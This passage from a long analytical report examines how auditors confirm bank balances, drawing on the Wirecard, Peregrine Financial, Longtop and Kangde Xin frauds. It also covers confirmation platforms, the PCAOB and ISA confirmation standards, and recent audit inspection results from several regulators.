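EY now had statements from the banks, which it had lacked in earlier years. When EY showed the documents to BDO and BPI, both banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. BDO said that one of its marketing officers appeared to have made a false certificate. BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents. The governor of the Philippine central bank said that none of the missing money had entered the country's financial system.

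According to the banks, junior employees had helped with the forgery. They had access to the banks' stationery and perhaps the authority to sign letters, but they could not add €1.9 billion to the ledger. The certificates were therefore no better evidence of the money than Citadelle's letters. The banks' head offices could expose the forgery because they checked the ledger. An auditor needs an answer from someone who has checked it, through a route that no single employee can control.

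On 16 June 2020 EY wrote to Thomas Eichelmann, the chairman of Wirecard's supervisory board, about possible irregularities. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard disclosed the missing money on 18 June and filed for insolvency a week later.

### EY's defence

EY has repeatedly said that it was deceived and that its auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith", The Irish Times reported. The deception was elaborate, with supposed confirmations coming from partners, a trustee and people inside two banks, so more outsiders helped to mislead the auditors than at Parmalat or Satyam. Rödl & Partner also credited EY with studying the partner business closely. It noted that under German standards an auditor is not a criminal investigator and may treat documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise.

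That last condition is the problem for EY, because by the end of March 2016 its staff had been unable to find PayEasy's office, had seen an unknown company pay PayEasy's debts, and had read the trustee's denial that it held any money.

EY's more specific reason for not going to OCBC was that Singapore's bank secrecy laws legally required it to rely on information from the trustee, according to The Irish Times. A letter from EY alone would not have been enough, because the bank could not simply have disclosed Citadelle's accounts. But secrecy normally protects the customer, who can consent to disclosure, so EY could have asked Citadelle to authorise a reply from OCBC. A refusal would have been informative. If the law had ruled out every route to the bank, EY would still have had weak evidence for a very large balance, and could have said so in its opinion. The American rule on confirming cash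 held by third parties came later and did not govern these audits.

### Sanctions, lawsuits and the Munich trial

In April 2023 Apas, the German audit regulator, announced that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard and Wirecard Bank from 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The ban did not affect EY's existing clients. Apas also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each.

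After Wambach's team presented its addendum in May 2021, Lisa Paus, a Green member of the inquiry committee, said it was hard to imagine that courts would not find gross negligence. But in February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court ruled that investors could not include their claims against EY in the model case, a German procedure in which one court settles questions common to thousands of suits. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the audits had been adequate. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (November 2026) reported that 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing.

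Markus Braun, the former chief executive, is on criminal trial with two other managers, Bellenhaus and von Erffa. The auditors are not defendants in this trial. Braun says that Marsalek, who fled in 2020 and is still missing, deceived him. In September 2026 the judges gave detailed reasons for doubting Braun's claim to be a victim, and a long prison sentence became more likely, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

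Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported in December that Braun planned to speak for a whole day before the verdict. The court has been hearing the case since December 2022 and has sat for more than 300 days. It intends to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

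## Peregrine Financial, 2012: electronic confirmation and control of the channel

Russell Wasendorf, who founded the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, forged bank statements for nearly twenty years and answered the letters that auditors meant for his bank. He rented the post office box to which the letters went, so he didn't need help from bank employees, as whoever produced Wirecard's Philippine certificates had. His fraud ended in July 2012, when his regulator stopped using letters and arranged to question the bank through an online service.

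A futures broker holds its customers' money as security for their trades, and American law requires it to keep that money in separate ("segregated") accounts. Peregrine reported its segregated balances every day to the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, and every month to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator. The NFA also audited the firm regularly. On 6 July 2012 Peregrine reported holding about $380 million of customer money, just over half of it in a U.S. Bank account that actually held about $5 million.

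### A post office box in Cedar Falls

Much of what is known about Wasendorf's method comes from *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*, a 2014 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa in the CFTC's lawsuit against the bank over its handling of the money. Peregrine opened the account in 1992 at a bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa, that later merged into U.S. Bank. Wasendorf rented P.O. Box 706 in the same town and forged a bank statement that gave the box as the bank's address. He apparently sent this statement to the NFA and the CFTC. When they later wrote to the bank, he collected the letters, altered bank statements with Photoshop and an inkjet printer, and sent his own replies.

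The NFA's president, Daniel Roth, testified that the NFA instead took the address from a letter in which the bank supposedly acknowledged that the account held customers' money (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012). In both versions, the address came from a document that Wasendorf had forged. Roth added that banks often use post office boxes to handle the volume of confirmation requests, so the box did not look odd. But anyone can rent a box, which makes it all the more important to ask the bank whether the box belongs to it.

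Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, who worked alone, wrote to the same box. The CFTC (2013) found that she had relied on Peregrine's accounting staff to prepare the request, name the recipient and supply the envelope. She posted the request herself, as Equity Funding's auditors had done when they wrote to a false bank office. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature on the reply, so he had written both the NFA's confirmation of the account and the auditor's. The CFTC permanently barred Veraja-Snelling from practising before it.

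He controlled information inside Peregrine in a similar way. The NFA hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group (BRG), to review its audits, and *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report* (Finberg, 2013) quoted many of its findings. Only Wasendorf had access to the original U.S. Bank statements, and some NFA auditors did not know this. His accounting staff worked from his copies, so they could reconcile the books honestly and still get a false result.

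In January 2008, Wasendorf instructed the bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account. In October 2009, he asked it to direct all inquiries about the account to two named officers, and he repeatedly asked it to tell him if anyone had questions. One of the officers, Hope Timmerman, testified that he was more persistent about this than other clients, but she never asked him why.

Timmerman had also seen Peregrine's false figures for customer money in the financial statements and regulatory filings she collected when Wasendorf applied for loans. But Wasendorf had led the bank's staff to believe that Peregrine did most of its banking elsewhere, so the small balance at U.S. Bank gave them no reason to doubt those figures.

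### The accurate reply of May 2011

In May 2011 the NFA received an accurate balance. Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked Timmerman to confirm the balance. Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million, but the form she emailed to the NFA on Friday 13 May stated that the account held $7,181,336.36.

Wasendorf heard about the reply from either Timmerman or the compliance officer. He told Timmerman that the confirmation contained a mistake and got a copy of the form from her. On the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" form with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. The NFA accepted it without question or further investigation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa.

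RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), an industry blog post, summarises BRG's findings on how this happened. The supervisor in charge of the fieldwork never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's. The junior auditor who assembled the papers accepted the corrected copy and assumed the supervisor would deal with any problem.

The correction could have been honest, since Peregrine had five accounts at U.S. Bank and an employee could have read the balance of the wrong one. But like the second reply from Wirecard's trustee, it came only after the audited company had learned of the first answer, so the NFA should have given it little weight against that answer. The NFA could have settled the matter by replying to Timmerman's email.

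Timmerman, a U.S. Bank employee, replied to the NFA by email on a form that gave P.O. Box 706 as the bank's address. Under the American standard now in force, a reply from a different address than the one on the request may be a sign that somebody has intercepted it. Here the reply was genuine and the address on the form was false. An auditor who sees such a mismatch should find out which address belongs to the bank rather than simply discard the reply.

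Roth told the Senate in August 2012 that the 2011 confirmation was inflated. He did not mention the accurate one, though he said that the full facts were not yet known. BRG judged the NFA favourably overall, finding that its audits were competent and followed the industry's standard programme, and that Wasendorf's forgeries were convincing. It also found that the auditors showed too little professional scepticism and were often inexperienced. Of the 23 NFA employees who had audited Peregrine since 1995, 18 had come straight from college.

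The forgeries were good enough to excuse the NFA for the years in which it saw nothing else, but they do little to excuse it for May 2011. Regulators had also had reason to suspect Peregrine since 1999, when a CFTC audit concluded that the firm had made intentional misstatements and had apparently tried to mislead the auditors. The CFTC did not audit Peregrine again until 2007, and then only in a limited review.

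### How the fraud ended

The NFA began its next audit in mid-June 2012 and told Peregrine it would now confirm bank balances through a website, Confirmation.com. NFA staff had entered the details by the first week of July, but Peregrine still had to authorise the request. Wasendorf had the authorisation form for a week and approved it on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide outside Peregrine's office, leaving a signed confession in his car. He wrote, "The forgeries started nearly 20 years ago and have gone undetected until now," as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*.

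That day the NFA and the CFTC held a conference call with Peregrine's staff, sent them to the bank, and had the bank manager join the call and give the true balance. Wasendorf pleaded guilty in September to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers, and in January 2013 the court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

Sanchez and Dunne (2017) write in *An Empire Built On A Lie*, a teaching case on confirmations, that the fraud unravelled only when the auditors used an electronic service. The timing supports this, but Roth mentioned no reply through the website and said the balance came from a bank manager by telephone. The switch to electronic confirmation apparently worked because Wasendorf could see that the next request would bypass his post office box. This is good evidence that he feared the new channel, but one case can't show how often such a service catches fraud.

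The NFA's chairman said its auditors were "the ones that uncovered this whole thing". RCM Alternatives disputed this, citing an NFA director's statement to BRG that Bank of America had stopped accepting paper confirmations after 2008. The move to electronic confirmation was therefore partly forced on the NFA, though the NFA did decide to use it at Peregrine. A stronger objection to the chairman's claim is that NFA staff had been sent the true balance almost fourteen months earlier.

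### How a confirmation platform works

A confirmation platform is a website, run by a company independent of both sides, that carries requests and replies between auditors and banks. A confirmation typically goes through these stages:

1. **Registration.** The bank and the audit firm each open an account, and the platform checks that they are who they claim to be.
2. **Request.** The auditor selects the bank from the platform's list and enters the company's name, the account and the date.
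3. **Authorisation.** Someone with authority at the company gives permission for the bank to release the information.
4. **Answer.** A bank employee logs in, looks up the account in the bank's records and enters the balance.
5. **Return.** The auditor logs in and reads the reply on the platform.

The company can intervene only at the third stage, by approving, delaying or refusing. The older methods give a forger several chances to intervene.

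| Step | Post | Fax | Email | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bank | Give the auditor a false street address or a rented box | Give the auditor a false number | Register a web domain that resembles the bank's | Register a false bank with the platform |
| Carrying the request | Offer to post the letter, then change it or throw it away | Take the page from a shared machine | Get into the recipient's mailbox | Steal a login or break into the platform |
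| Answering | Fill in the form and copy a signature | Do the same, with a blurred copy to hide the joins | Edit a PDF | Persuade a bank employee to enter a false balance |
| Returning the reply | Post it from a suitable town | Program the machine to print the bank's number | Fake the sender's address | Break into the platform or the auditor's account |

Most of the forgeries in the earlier cases happened at the steps in the first two rows. Equity Funding and Peregrine supplied false addresses, and Satyam posted the auditors' letters itself. Fax and email are faster than post, but a company that supplies the fax number or email address still controls these steps. A platform helps mainly because it finds and checks the bank once, for every auditor, without using the audited company's information.

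The authorisation stage still helps a dishonest company, because the company learns that a request is coming. Wasendorf could not have found $200 million in a week, but a company with a smaller gap might borrow enough to cover it for a day. An auditor can reduce this risk by obtaining permission early, before the company knows which dates and accounts the requests will cover. A refusal is also grounds for suspicion, since an honest company seldom has a reason to keep its auditor from its bank.

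### What the American and international standards require

The PCAOB (2023) rewrote AS 2310, its confirmation standard, partly because auditors' methods had changed so much since the early 1990s. Many American banks, and a growing number elsewhere, now answer auditors' requests only through an intermediary such as a confirmation platform. The PCAOB also cited Wirecard as one of the frauds that had drawn attention to how auditors confirm cash.

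Under the new text, the auditor must control the whole confirmation channel. For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either confirm the balance with that party or read it in that party's own records.

Veraja-Snelling mailed her request herself, so the requirement that would have mattered most in her case is that auditors make sure requests are properly addressed. The PCAOB did not specify how to do this. Some auditors compare the addresses a company gives them with those on the bank's own website. One commenter on the draft argued against any specific duty to check, because it would not deter people determined to deceive auditors. The PCAOB called the check "critically important" and kept it. The commenter may be right about a forger skilled enough to build a convincing bank website, but Wasendorf used a rented post office box, which a call to the bank's published telephone number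 could have exposed.

An auditor who uses a platform must also assess it. PCAOB rules divide the work into three parts:

- The auditor must understand how the platform prevents anyone from intercepting or altering messages.
- The auditor must establish that these controls are well designed and really work. If the evidence for this comes from earlier in the year, the auditor has to consider whether it is still good enough.
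- The auditor must consider whether the audited company could override the controls, for example because it owns part of the platform or has a contract that gives it special rights.

The auditor may not use the platform for that confirmation if the company could override the controls, or if the controls are inadequate and the auditor can't compensate with other work. The third requirement addresses the problem that Bishops Bank and Wirecard Bank belonged to the groups whose claims they supported.

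An auditor who reads the bank's records directly doesn't depend on an employee to write the reply. The NFA moved toward direct access after Peregrine. Roth told the Senate in August 2012 that brokers would have to give their regulator view-only online access to customer accounts, so that it could check any balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank. He also planned to collect daily balances from the banks and have software compare them with the brokers' reports. But the auditor has to see the bank's live website, since Wasendorf's forgeries included printouts of online balance reports.

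ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, also requires the auditor to control the channel, but it differs from AS 2310 in several ways that matter here:

- It does not make confirmation of cash compulsory. A companion standard, ISA 330, requires auditors only to consider whether to use confirmations.
- It allows auditors to rely on negative requests alone if the risk is low and certain other conditions hold, which the PCAOB does not.
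- Its guidance suggests checks that an auditor may carry out when a bank answers through a third party, whereas AS 2310 requires an assessment.
- It is stricter about refusals. If managers will not let the auditor write to someone, the auditor must ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid and consider whether the refusal points to fraud. AS 2310 has no matching paragraph. McKesson's president made exactly this kind of request in the 1930s.

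Some commenters on the American draft asked the PCAOB to align its rules with the international ones, but it chose to keep certain differences. The international rules may soon become stricter, because the IAASB's proposed revision of ISA 500 would also apply to confirmation replies.

The American rule seems better for bank balances. Satyam's auditors defended their reliance on deposit receipts by pointing to their discretion over confirmations, and a rule that leaves the choice to auditors will always allow that defence. But a compulsory request can still go to a false address, so the duty to confirm cash achieves little unless auditors also carry out their duty to check where the request is going.

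### Where a platform stops helping

An electronic confirmation platform reaches only the banks that have joined it, and a company that invents an account can choose a bank that hasn't. If a company's largest deposit is at the one bank an auditor can't reach electronically, the auditor should check that deposit more closely. But when a bank stops using paper, it becomes harder to forge a letter from it. Parmalat forged a letter from Bank of America in 2003. The bank later stopped accepting paper requests, so a similar letter today should arouse suspicion at once.

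Auditors who use a platform also depend on its checks. If Wasendorf had managed to register as U.S. Bank, every auditor who selected that bank would have written to him, probably with more confidence than they would have had in a letter to a post office box. The PCAOB points out that a platform's controls may not cover validating addresses, in which case the auditor still has to do it. Many auditors assess a platform by reading another accounting firm's report on tests of its controls. This is reasonable, because hundreds of audit teams can't each inspect the same system, but it means they are relying on someone else's audit.

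Confirming a balance leaves other questions open. After BRG's review, RCM Alternatives asked who would confirm that banks treated customer accounts as segregated and who would look at the money leaving them. At Peregrine, the bank officers who managed the relationship did not understand that the account held customers' money. Between June 2008 and July 2012, Wasendorf took a net $35.7 million out of it for purposes unrelated to customers, including a transfer of almost $2.5 million to his former wife's savings account.

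A platform also cannot make auditors trust the right reply. If Timmerman had sent her answer through a secure website in 2011, Wasendorf could still have learned of it and sent the NFA a false correction by another route. To be safe, the NFA would have had to insist that any correction come through the same website.

The bank employee who enters the balance may also be dishonest or under pressure. The PCAOB warns that staff at a confirming party may be easier to influence if the audited company is one of that party's main customers. The court's account gives no sign that U.S. Bank's staff lied for Wasendorf, but they ate at his restaurants, donated to his charity and received invitations to his wedding, and the bank was looking for more of his business.

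The hypothetical auditor from the McKesson example, who starts out 90% sure that the cash exists, can show how much a better channel is worth. Assume again that a confirmation arrives in 98% of cases where the cash exists. If the cash is missing, assume that a false confirmation arrives 95% of the time when the company controls the channel and 2% of the time when it doesn't. The remaining question is how often a company with missing cash would control the channel:

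| Chance that the company controls the channel | Auditor's confidence after a confirmation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 99.7% |
| 0% | 99.8% |

Most of the gain comes from reducing that chance from 50% to 10%, which checking an address might achieve. Even a perfect channel leaves the 2% of cases in which the bank itself confirms money that isn't there. That figure is also a guess, and it could be much too low if bank employees are helping the company deceive its auditor.

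## Longtop and Kangde Xin: when the bank itself gives a misleading answer

Bank employees apparently helped deceive the auditor of Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese financial software company listed in New York. Deloitte's Shanghai firm had approved Longtop's accounts six years in a row before it went back to the banks in 2011 and learned that their earlier replies were false.

Nobody at Bank of Beijing needed to lie in the case of Kangde Xin, a laminating film maker listed in Shenzhen. At the end of 2018 the company reported 12.2 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in accounts at the bank, but the accounts were empty. The bank had agreed with Kangde Xin's controlling shareholder to move any money that reached them into the shareholder's own accounts.

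### Longtop: two answers from the same banks

According to Deloitte's resignation letter, reprinted in Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff*, the firm followed up some of its bank confirmations with visits while auditing Longtop for the year to 31 March 2011. Bank staff told Deloitte that earlier replies were false and that they had no record of certain transactions. They reported deposits that differed significantly from those in the earlier replies and in Longtop's books, and large loans that appeared in neither. The false replies had therefore hidden debts as well as confirming false cash balances.

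Deloitte began a formal second round of confirmations on 17 May. Longtop's managers, including the chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. The company called banks to say that Deloitte was not its auditor, and its staff seized confirmation papers on bank premises. They threatened to keep Deloitte's team in Longtop's offices unless it left its audit files behind, and then took some of the working papers.

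The obstruction was itself strong evidence, because a company with money in the bank has little reason to stop its auditor from asking about it. On 20 May the chairman, Jia Xiao Gong, telephoned a Deloitte partner and admitted to "fake revenue in the past" and "fake cash recorded on the books". When the partner asked who was involved, Jia answered "senior management". Deloitte resigned on 22 May, according to the SEC.

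The letter doesn't explain how the false replies came about. A column excerpted in RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) called the affair an apparent "tale of corrupt bankers". It inferred that Deloitte had gone to the banks' head offices this time, not the local branches that had previously confirmed the money. Another excerpt, in China Digital Times, adds that Deloitte had received the earlier confirmations directly from the banks, whereas Satyam's auditors had relied on Satyam to provide theirs.

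If the column is right, Deloitte controlled the confirmation channel properly and bank staff lied to it. But the letter doesn't mention head offices or corrupt staff, and someone could have intercepted the earlier requests, as Wasendorf did at Peregrine.

Deloitte's working papers might settle the question, but the SEC struggled to get them. It subpoenaed them on 27 May 2011, according to White & Case's *Federal Court Sides with SEC*, and went to court in September when Deloitte did not comply. Deloitte argued that Chinese law barred it from handing them over. In 2014 the SEC and Deloitte jointly asked the court to dismiss the case.

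An auditor can learn a lot by asking a second office of the same bank. If a branch is no more reliable than the hypothetical trustee in the Wirecard example, its confirmation that the money exists raises the auditor's confidence only from 90% to about 94.6%. Another confirmation from the same branch a year later adds almost nothing, because an employee who has lied once will probably lie again. But if the head office falsely confirms missing money only 2% of the time, independently of the branch, its confirmation raises the auditor's confidence further, to about 99.9%.

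According to the column, Deloitte had acted properly. It tested replies that already looked satisfactory, which the auditors of Parmalat and Satyam had not done, and resigned when it learned the truth. That doesn't explain why Longtop passed six audits first. Deloitte did not say why it went back to check. Earlier in 2011 it had resigned as auditor of another Chinese company, China MediaExpress, partly because of questions about bank confirmations, and that may have prompted the visits.

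### Kangde Xin: 12.2 billion yuan in empty accounts

Large corporate groups often pool their cash. The bank moves money from the subsidiaries' accounts into a central one, so that one subsidiary doesn't have to borrow while another has cash to spare. After the transfer, the subsidiary has a claim on the owner of the central account instead of money in the bank.

Kangde Investment Group, the controlling shareholder, signed a cash-management agreement of this kind with Bank of Beijing's Xidan branch. The China Securities Regulatory Commission penalised Kangde Xin in 2020, and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *关于对康得新复合材料集团股份有限公司及相关当事人给予纪律处分的决定* (2021), a disciplinary decision, draws on the commission's findings. The bank swept four accounts belonging to Kangde Xin and three subsidiaries, in real time and in full, into one account of the shareholder's. The decision compares the reported balances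 with the real ones, here in billions of yuan:

| End of | All bank deposits reported | Reported in the four accounts | Really in the four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.57 | 4.60 | 0 |
| 2016 | 14.69 | 6.16 | 0 |
| 2017 | 17.78 | 10.29 | 0 |
| 2018 | 14.45 | 12.21 | 0 |

Pooling does not distort a listed company's consolidated accounts if the company owns the central account. Here the central account belonged to Kangde Xin's controlling shareholder, which was outside those consolidated accounts, so the money had left the company. At best, the shareholder owed Kangde Xin 12.2 billion yuan, which is a much riskier asset than a bank deposit.

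Most of the swept money came back as payment for fictitious sales, according to Kangde Xin's *关于前期会计差错更正的公告* (2021), a formal correction of its accounts. This could inflate the cash balance. As a simplified example, suppose one of the accounts receives 100 million yuan. The bank sweeps it to the shareholder, but Kangde Xin's books still show it. The shareholder then routes the same money to a supposed customer, who pays it to Kangde Xin for goods that don't exist. The books now show 200 million, and the bank sweeps the account again. After nine such payments, the books show 1 billion yuan, although there was never more than 100 million.

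This made the fraud harder to catch than Satyam's, where staff had to forge the receipts. An auditor who checked one of these payments against genuine bank records would have found a real transfer. To detect the fraud, the auditor would have had to find out where the customer got the money.

The exchange put the false profits from 2015 to 2018 at about 11.5 billion yuan, and all four years showed losses after the correction. Outsiders could also see a warning sign, because Kangde Xin was reporting more than 14 billion yuan in the bank when it began defaulting on its debts in late 2018, as Caixin's *Bank of Beijing Banned From Bond Underwriting for Kangde Xin Link* (2020) recounts. The regulator banned Zhong Yu, who controlled the company, and Wang Yu, its former finance director, from such posts for life, according to Caixin's *After $1.7 Billion Fraud, Kangde Xin on Cusp of Delisting* (2020).

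### A balance that exists and a balance the company can use

Neither the exchange's decision nor the company's correction records what Bank of Beijing told the auditor. The bank could have given either of two figures and defended it as accurate.

The 2020 guidelines for auditors and banks, *银行函证及回函工作操作指引*, by the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the China Banking Association, explain why. They distinguish two balances for an account in a cash pool. The "actual balance" is the money in the account at that moment, excluding anything the bank has moved elsewhere. The "own balance", which some banks confusingly call the "available balance", is the amount the account may draw on under the pooling agreement. For Kangde Xin's four accounts, the actual balance was zero, and the own balance would have been about 12.2 billion yuan if the agreement credited the accounts with everything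 swept from them.

Looking at the bank's website might not have helped. The guidelines warn that banks differ in how they show pooled accounts online and in reports. In the guidelines' worked example, the pooling agreement specifies which balance appears on the website and on monthly statements. An auditor could therefore log in to the bank's real system and see a misleading balance of 12.2 billion yuan.

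Suppose the auditor had written to the branch to ask whether the figure of 12.2 billion was correct. An honest employee looking at the account's own balance could have said yes. But the same figure would have appeared whether the shareholder had kept the money safe or spent all of it, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that Kangde Xin could use the money would have been close to 1. The auditor would have learned that the bank's records showed a balance, but not whether the company could withdraw it.

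The auditor would have done better to ask the bank whether the account belonged to a cash pool, how much money was actually in it at the year end, and who had received the rest. The 2020 form has a column for pooled accounts and another for freezes, pledges and other restrictions. Auditors must enter the actual balance, and an optional annex lists the sums moved in and out and the accounts they went to. In the worked example, a subsidiary's account holds 100,000 yuan after the bank moved a net 500,000 to its parent, and the auditor asks about the two amounts separately. For Kangde Xin, this form would have shown zero in the accounts and about 12.2 billion yuan with the shareholder.

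The auditor would then have needed to know whether the shareholder could pay the money back. The Chinese Institute (2019) notes that confirming a debt is more relevant to whether the debt exists than to whether the debtor can pay. With the shareholder's consent, the auditor could have asked for the balance of the shareholder's central account. If that account held far less than 12.2 billion yuan, Kangde Xin could not have withdrawn its money from the pool.

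Earlier audits can't fairly be judged by a form issued in 2020, but the problem was known while the fraud was going on. China's Ministry of Finance (2016) and the banking regulator told banks in a notice that the old form did not cover newer ways of moving money between companies and banks, and that some banks gave incomplete replies. Asking the bank was especially important because the shareholder had signed the pooling agreement with the bank, so an auditor reading Kangde Xin's contracts could have missed it.

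Kangde Xin had other deposits that existed but were not free to use. From 2016 to 2018, one of its subsidiaries pledged large certificates of deposit as security for the shareholder's debts of about 1.46 to 1.48 billion yuan, and the company did not disclose the pledges. A bank asked only for the balance could have truthfully confirmed those deposits, even though a lender could take them if the shareholder defaulted. The 2020 form includes a question about such pledges.

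The new form's guidelines tell banks that ordinary restrictions on custody and supervised accounts do not count as "other restrictions". A bank could therefore follow the instructions and still leave out a limit that matters to the auditor. For a very large balance, the auditor should also ask an open question about any agreement that affects withdrawals.

### Four ways an outside source loses independence

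A source outside the company is useful because its answer should change if the company's claim is false. The cases show four ways a company can prevent this, and a different test detects each one.

| What the audited party does | Example | Test | How the test can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the source | Bishops Bank, which belonged to Equity Funding | Look up the owners in an official register | Somebody else holds the shares on the company's behalf |
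| Bribes or pressures the source's staff | Apparently Longtop, and the bank employees behind Wirecard's Philippine certificates | Ask head office or another department | Head office passes the question back to the branch |
| Supplies the figures the source repeats | Wirecard's trustee, if Bellenhaus's testimony is true | Ask where the figure came from and obtain that record | The record is also a forgery |
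| Benefits from a contract that makes a literal answer misleading | Kangde Xin | Ask about pooling, pledges and other limits on withdrawals | The questions leave out the relevant limit |

Chinese rules now make the head-office test easier. Bank of China's head office answers all digital confirmation requests, and each reply covers the customer's business with every domestic branch. Such a reply would also have tested the Satyam auditors' theory that other branches held the missing deposits. The 2020 guidelines require a bank to have one employee prepare each reply and a supervisor check it. A later version, the Chinese Institute's *银行函证工作操作指引*, tells audit firms to send requests through a dedicated department and to use the banks' published addresses.

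Two people at a bank are harder to corrupt than one, but both may depend on the same records. When a trustee gives a balance, the auditor should ask whether the figure came from the bank's ledger or from a document the company supplied. Otherwise, the auditor may treat two matching replies as independent when both repeat the same claim. Two checks on an AI agent have the same problem if both rely on a log the agent can alter. The auditor should get the original record from whoever created it, because a source that is hiding something can also lie about where its figures came from.

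Bank of Beijing helped Kangde Xin sell short-term notes, and in 2020 an industry body suspended the bank from underwriting bonds for six months because it had checked the company poorly. The penalty was not for the bank's replies to auditors, and it doesn't show that anyone at the bank lied. But the bank was getting business from the company whose auditors it had to answer, which is a reason to check its replies against other sources.

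An auditor can't rely on just one test, because the right one depends on what has gone wrong. At Longtop, the same employees would probably have lied in answer to more precise questions too. At Kangde Xin, the head office might have read the same screen as the branch and repeated the 12.2 billion yuan figure.

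## What audit inspectors find about reliance on management's information

Frauds like Satyam and Wirecard are rare, so they show little about how auditors work in an ordinary year. Audit regulators also inspect ordinary audits, and their inspectors regularly find auditors who used a company's own reports without testing them or accepted managers' assumptions without challenging them enough. Inspectors publish much less about bank confirmations, probably because they seldom choose to look at cash.

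### How an inspection works

Inspectors pick some of an audit firm's finished audits and read parts of the working papers, the auditors' record of what they checked and how. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, mostly for fiscal years ending in 2024. The PCAOB chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Inspectors focused on the more complex and risky parts of each audit. In three of the 64, they decided that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.

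A deficiency of this kind doesn't show that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB often can't tell whether they were, because its inspectors work from the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to the company's managers or books. It did not classify any of the three Deloitte opinions as incorrect.

In Canada, audit firms must do extra work after a significant finding, which sometimes leads a company to correct its accounts. The Canadian Public Accountability Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 27 audits with significant findings in 2025 and four corrections since the previous annual report, though some of those corrections may stem from earlier inspections. Most of the deficient audits therefore seem to end with the accounts unchanged.

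Inspectors also depend on documents from the party they are checking, the audit firm. They can see that a bank letter arrived through the company if the auditor recorded that. But a good forgery looks as convincing to them as it did to the auditor.

Regulators warn that their samples are not representative, but some evidence suggests that choosing risky audits does not make the results look worse than they should. In its latest round, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator, added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that the quality of these audits did not differ significantly from that of the higher-risk ones. At Deloitte in 2023, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 9 of the 42 audits it had chosen by risk and 3 of the 14 others, which is 21% of each group. In 2025 all three deficient audits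 came from the risk-based group, but with so few cases this could be chance.

The rates could also be too low, because inspectors read only part of each file. CPAB points out that a file with no significant findings may still have problems in the parts inspectors did not read.

### The newest results

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results from its members. The table combines IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) with the British and Canadian reports. The American figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* and, for the audits of brokers, from Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) and King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

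| Regulator and year | Audits inspected | Result | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, 2025 | Listed companies audited by the four largest firms | 8% lacked enough evidence | 20% in 2024, 26% in 2023 |
| PCAOB, 2025 | 103 audits of brokers | 66% had faults | More than 75% in 2024 |
| FRC, 2025/26 | 116 | 21% needed more than limited improvements | 21% in 2024/25 |
| CPAB, 2025 | 120 | 23% had significant findings | 24% in 2024, 34% in 2023 |
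| IFIAR survey, 2025 | 836 listed companies audited by six global networks | 35% had at least one finding | 34% in 2024, 26% in 2022 |

The regulators define a finding in different ways, so these rates can't be used to rank countries. The trends also differ. British results were flat overall, although the number of audits needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. The international rate has risen three years in a row, and the networks had agreed with IFIAR to reduce it to 24% by 2027.

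The American figure for the four largest firms fell by more than half in a year. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the American profession's view, takes the falling rates as a sign that firms are making meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the drop was random and argues that auditors' work, the inspection method or the regulator's attitude must have changed.

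Erica Williams, who had chaired the PCAOB since January 2022, was forced out in July 2025. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Based on the totals in Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB imposed about three-quarters of all its penalties, by value, while Williams was chair.

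The new leadership can't have affected most of these audits, because firms had generally finished auditing the 2024 accounts before July 2025. It could have affected how inspectors judged them, but the rate had already started falling under Williams. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, the rate for the four largest firms was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. It seems unlikely that audit quality halved and then tripled within five years, so part of the movement probably comes from the inspections. The Canadian results also suggest this, because the same four networks showed no improvement there, with significant findings in 10 of 62 audits in 2025 and 8 of 65 the year before.

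### Reports the company made itself

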